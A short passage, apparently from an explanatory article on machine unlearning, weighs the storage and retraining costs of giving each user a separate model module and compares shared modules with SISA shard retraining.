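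Individual users are harder to plan for. The company knows that some will leave, but not which ones, so it would need a separate module for each user. Each module in the test on real data had 49.2 million weights, and 10,000 modules of that size would have 492 billion. Modules for one person's emails could be far smaller, but Roland and colleagues tested no more than 20 subjects. If a hundred users shared a module, the company would have to retrain it whenever one of them left, much as SISA retrains a shard.
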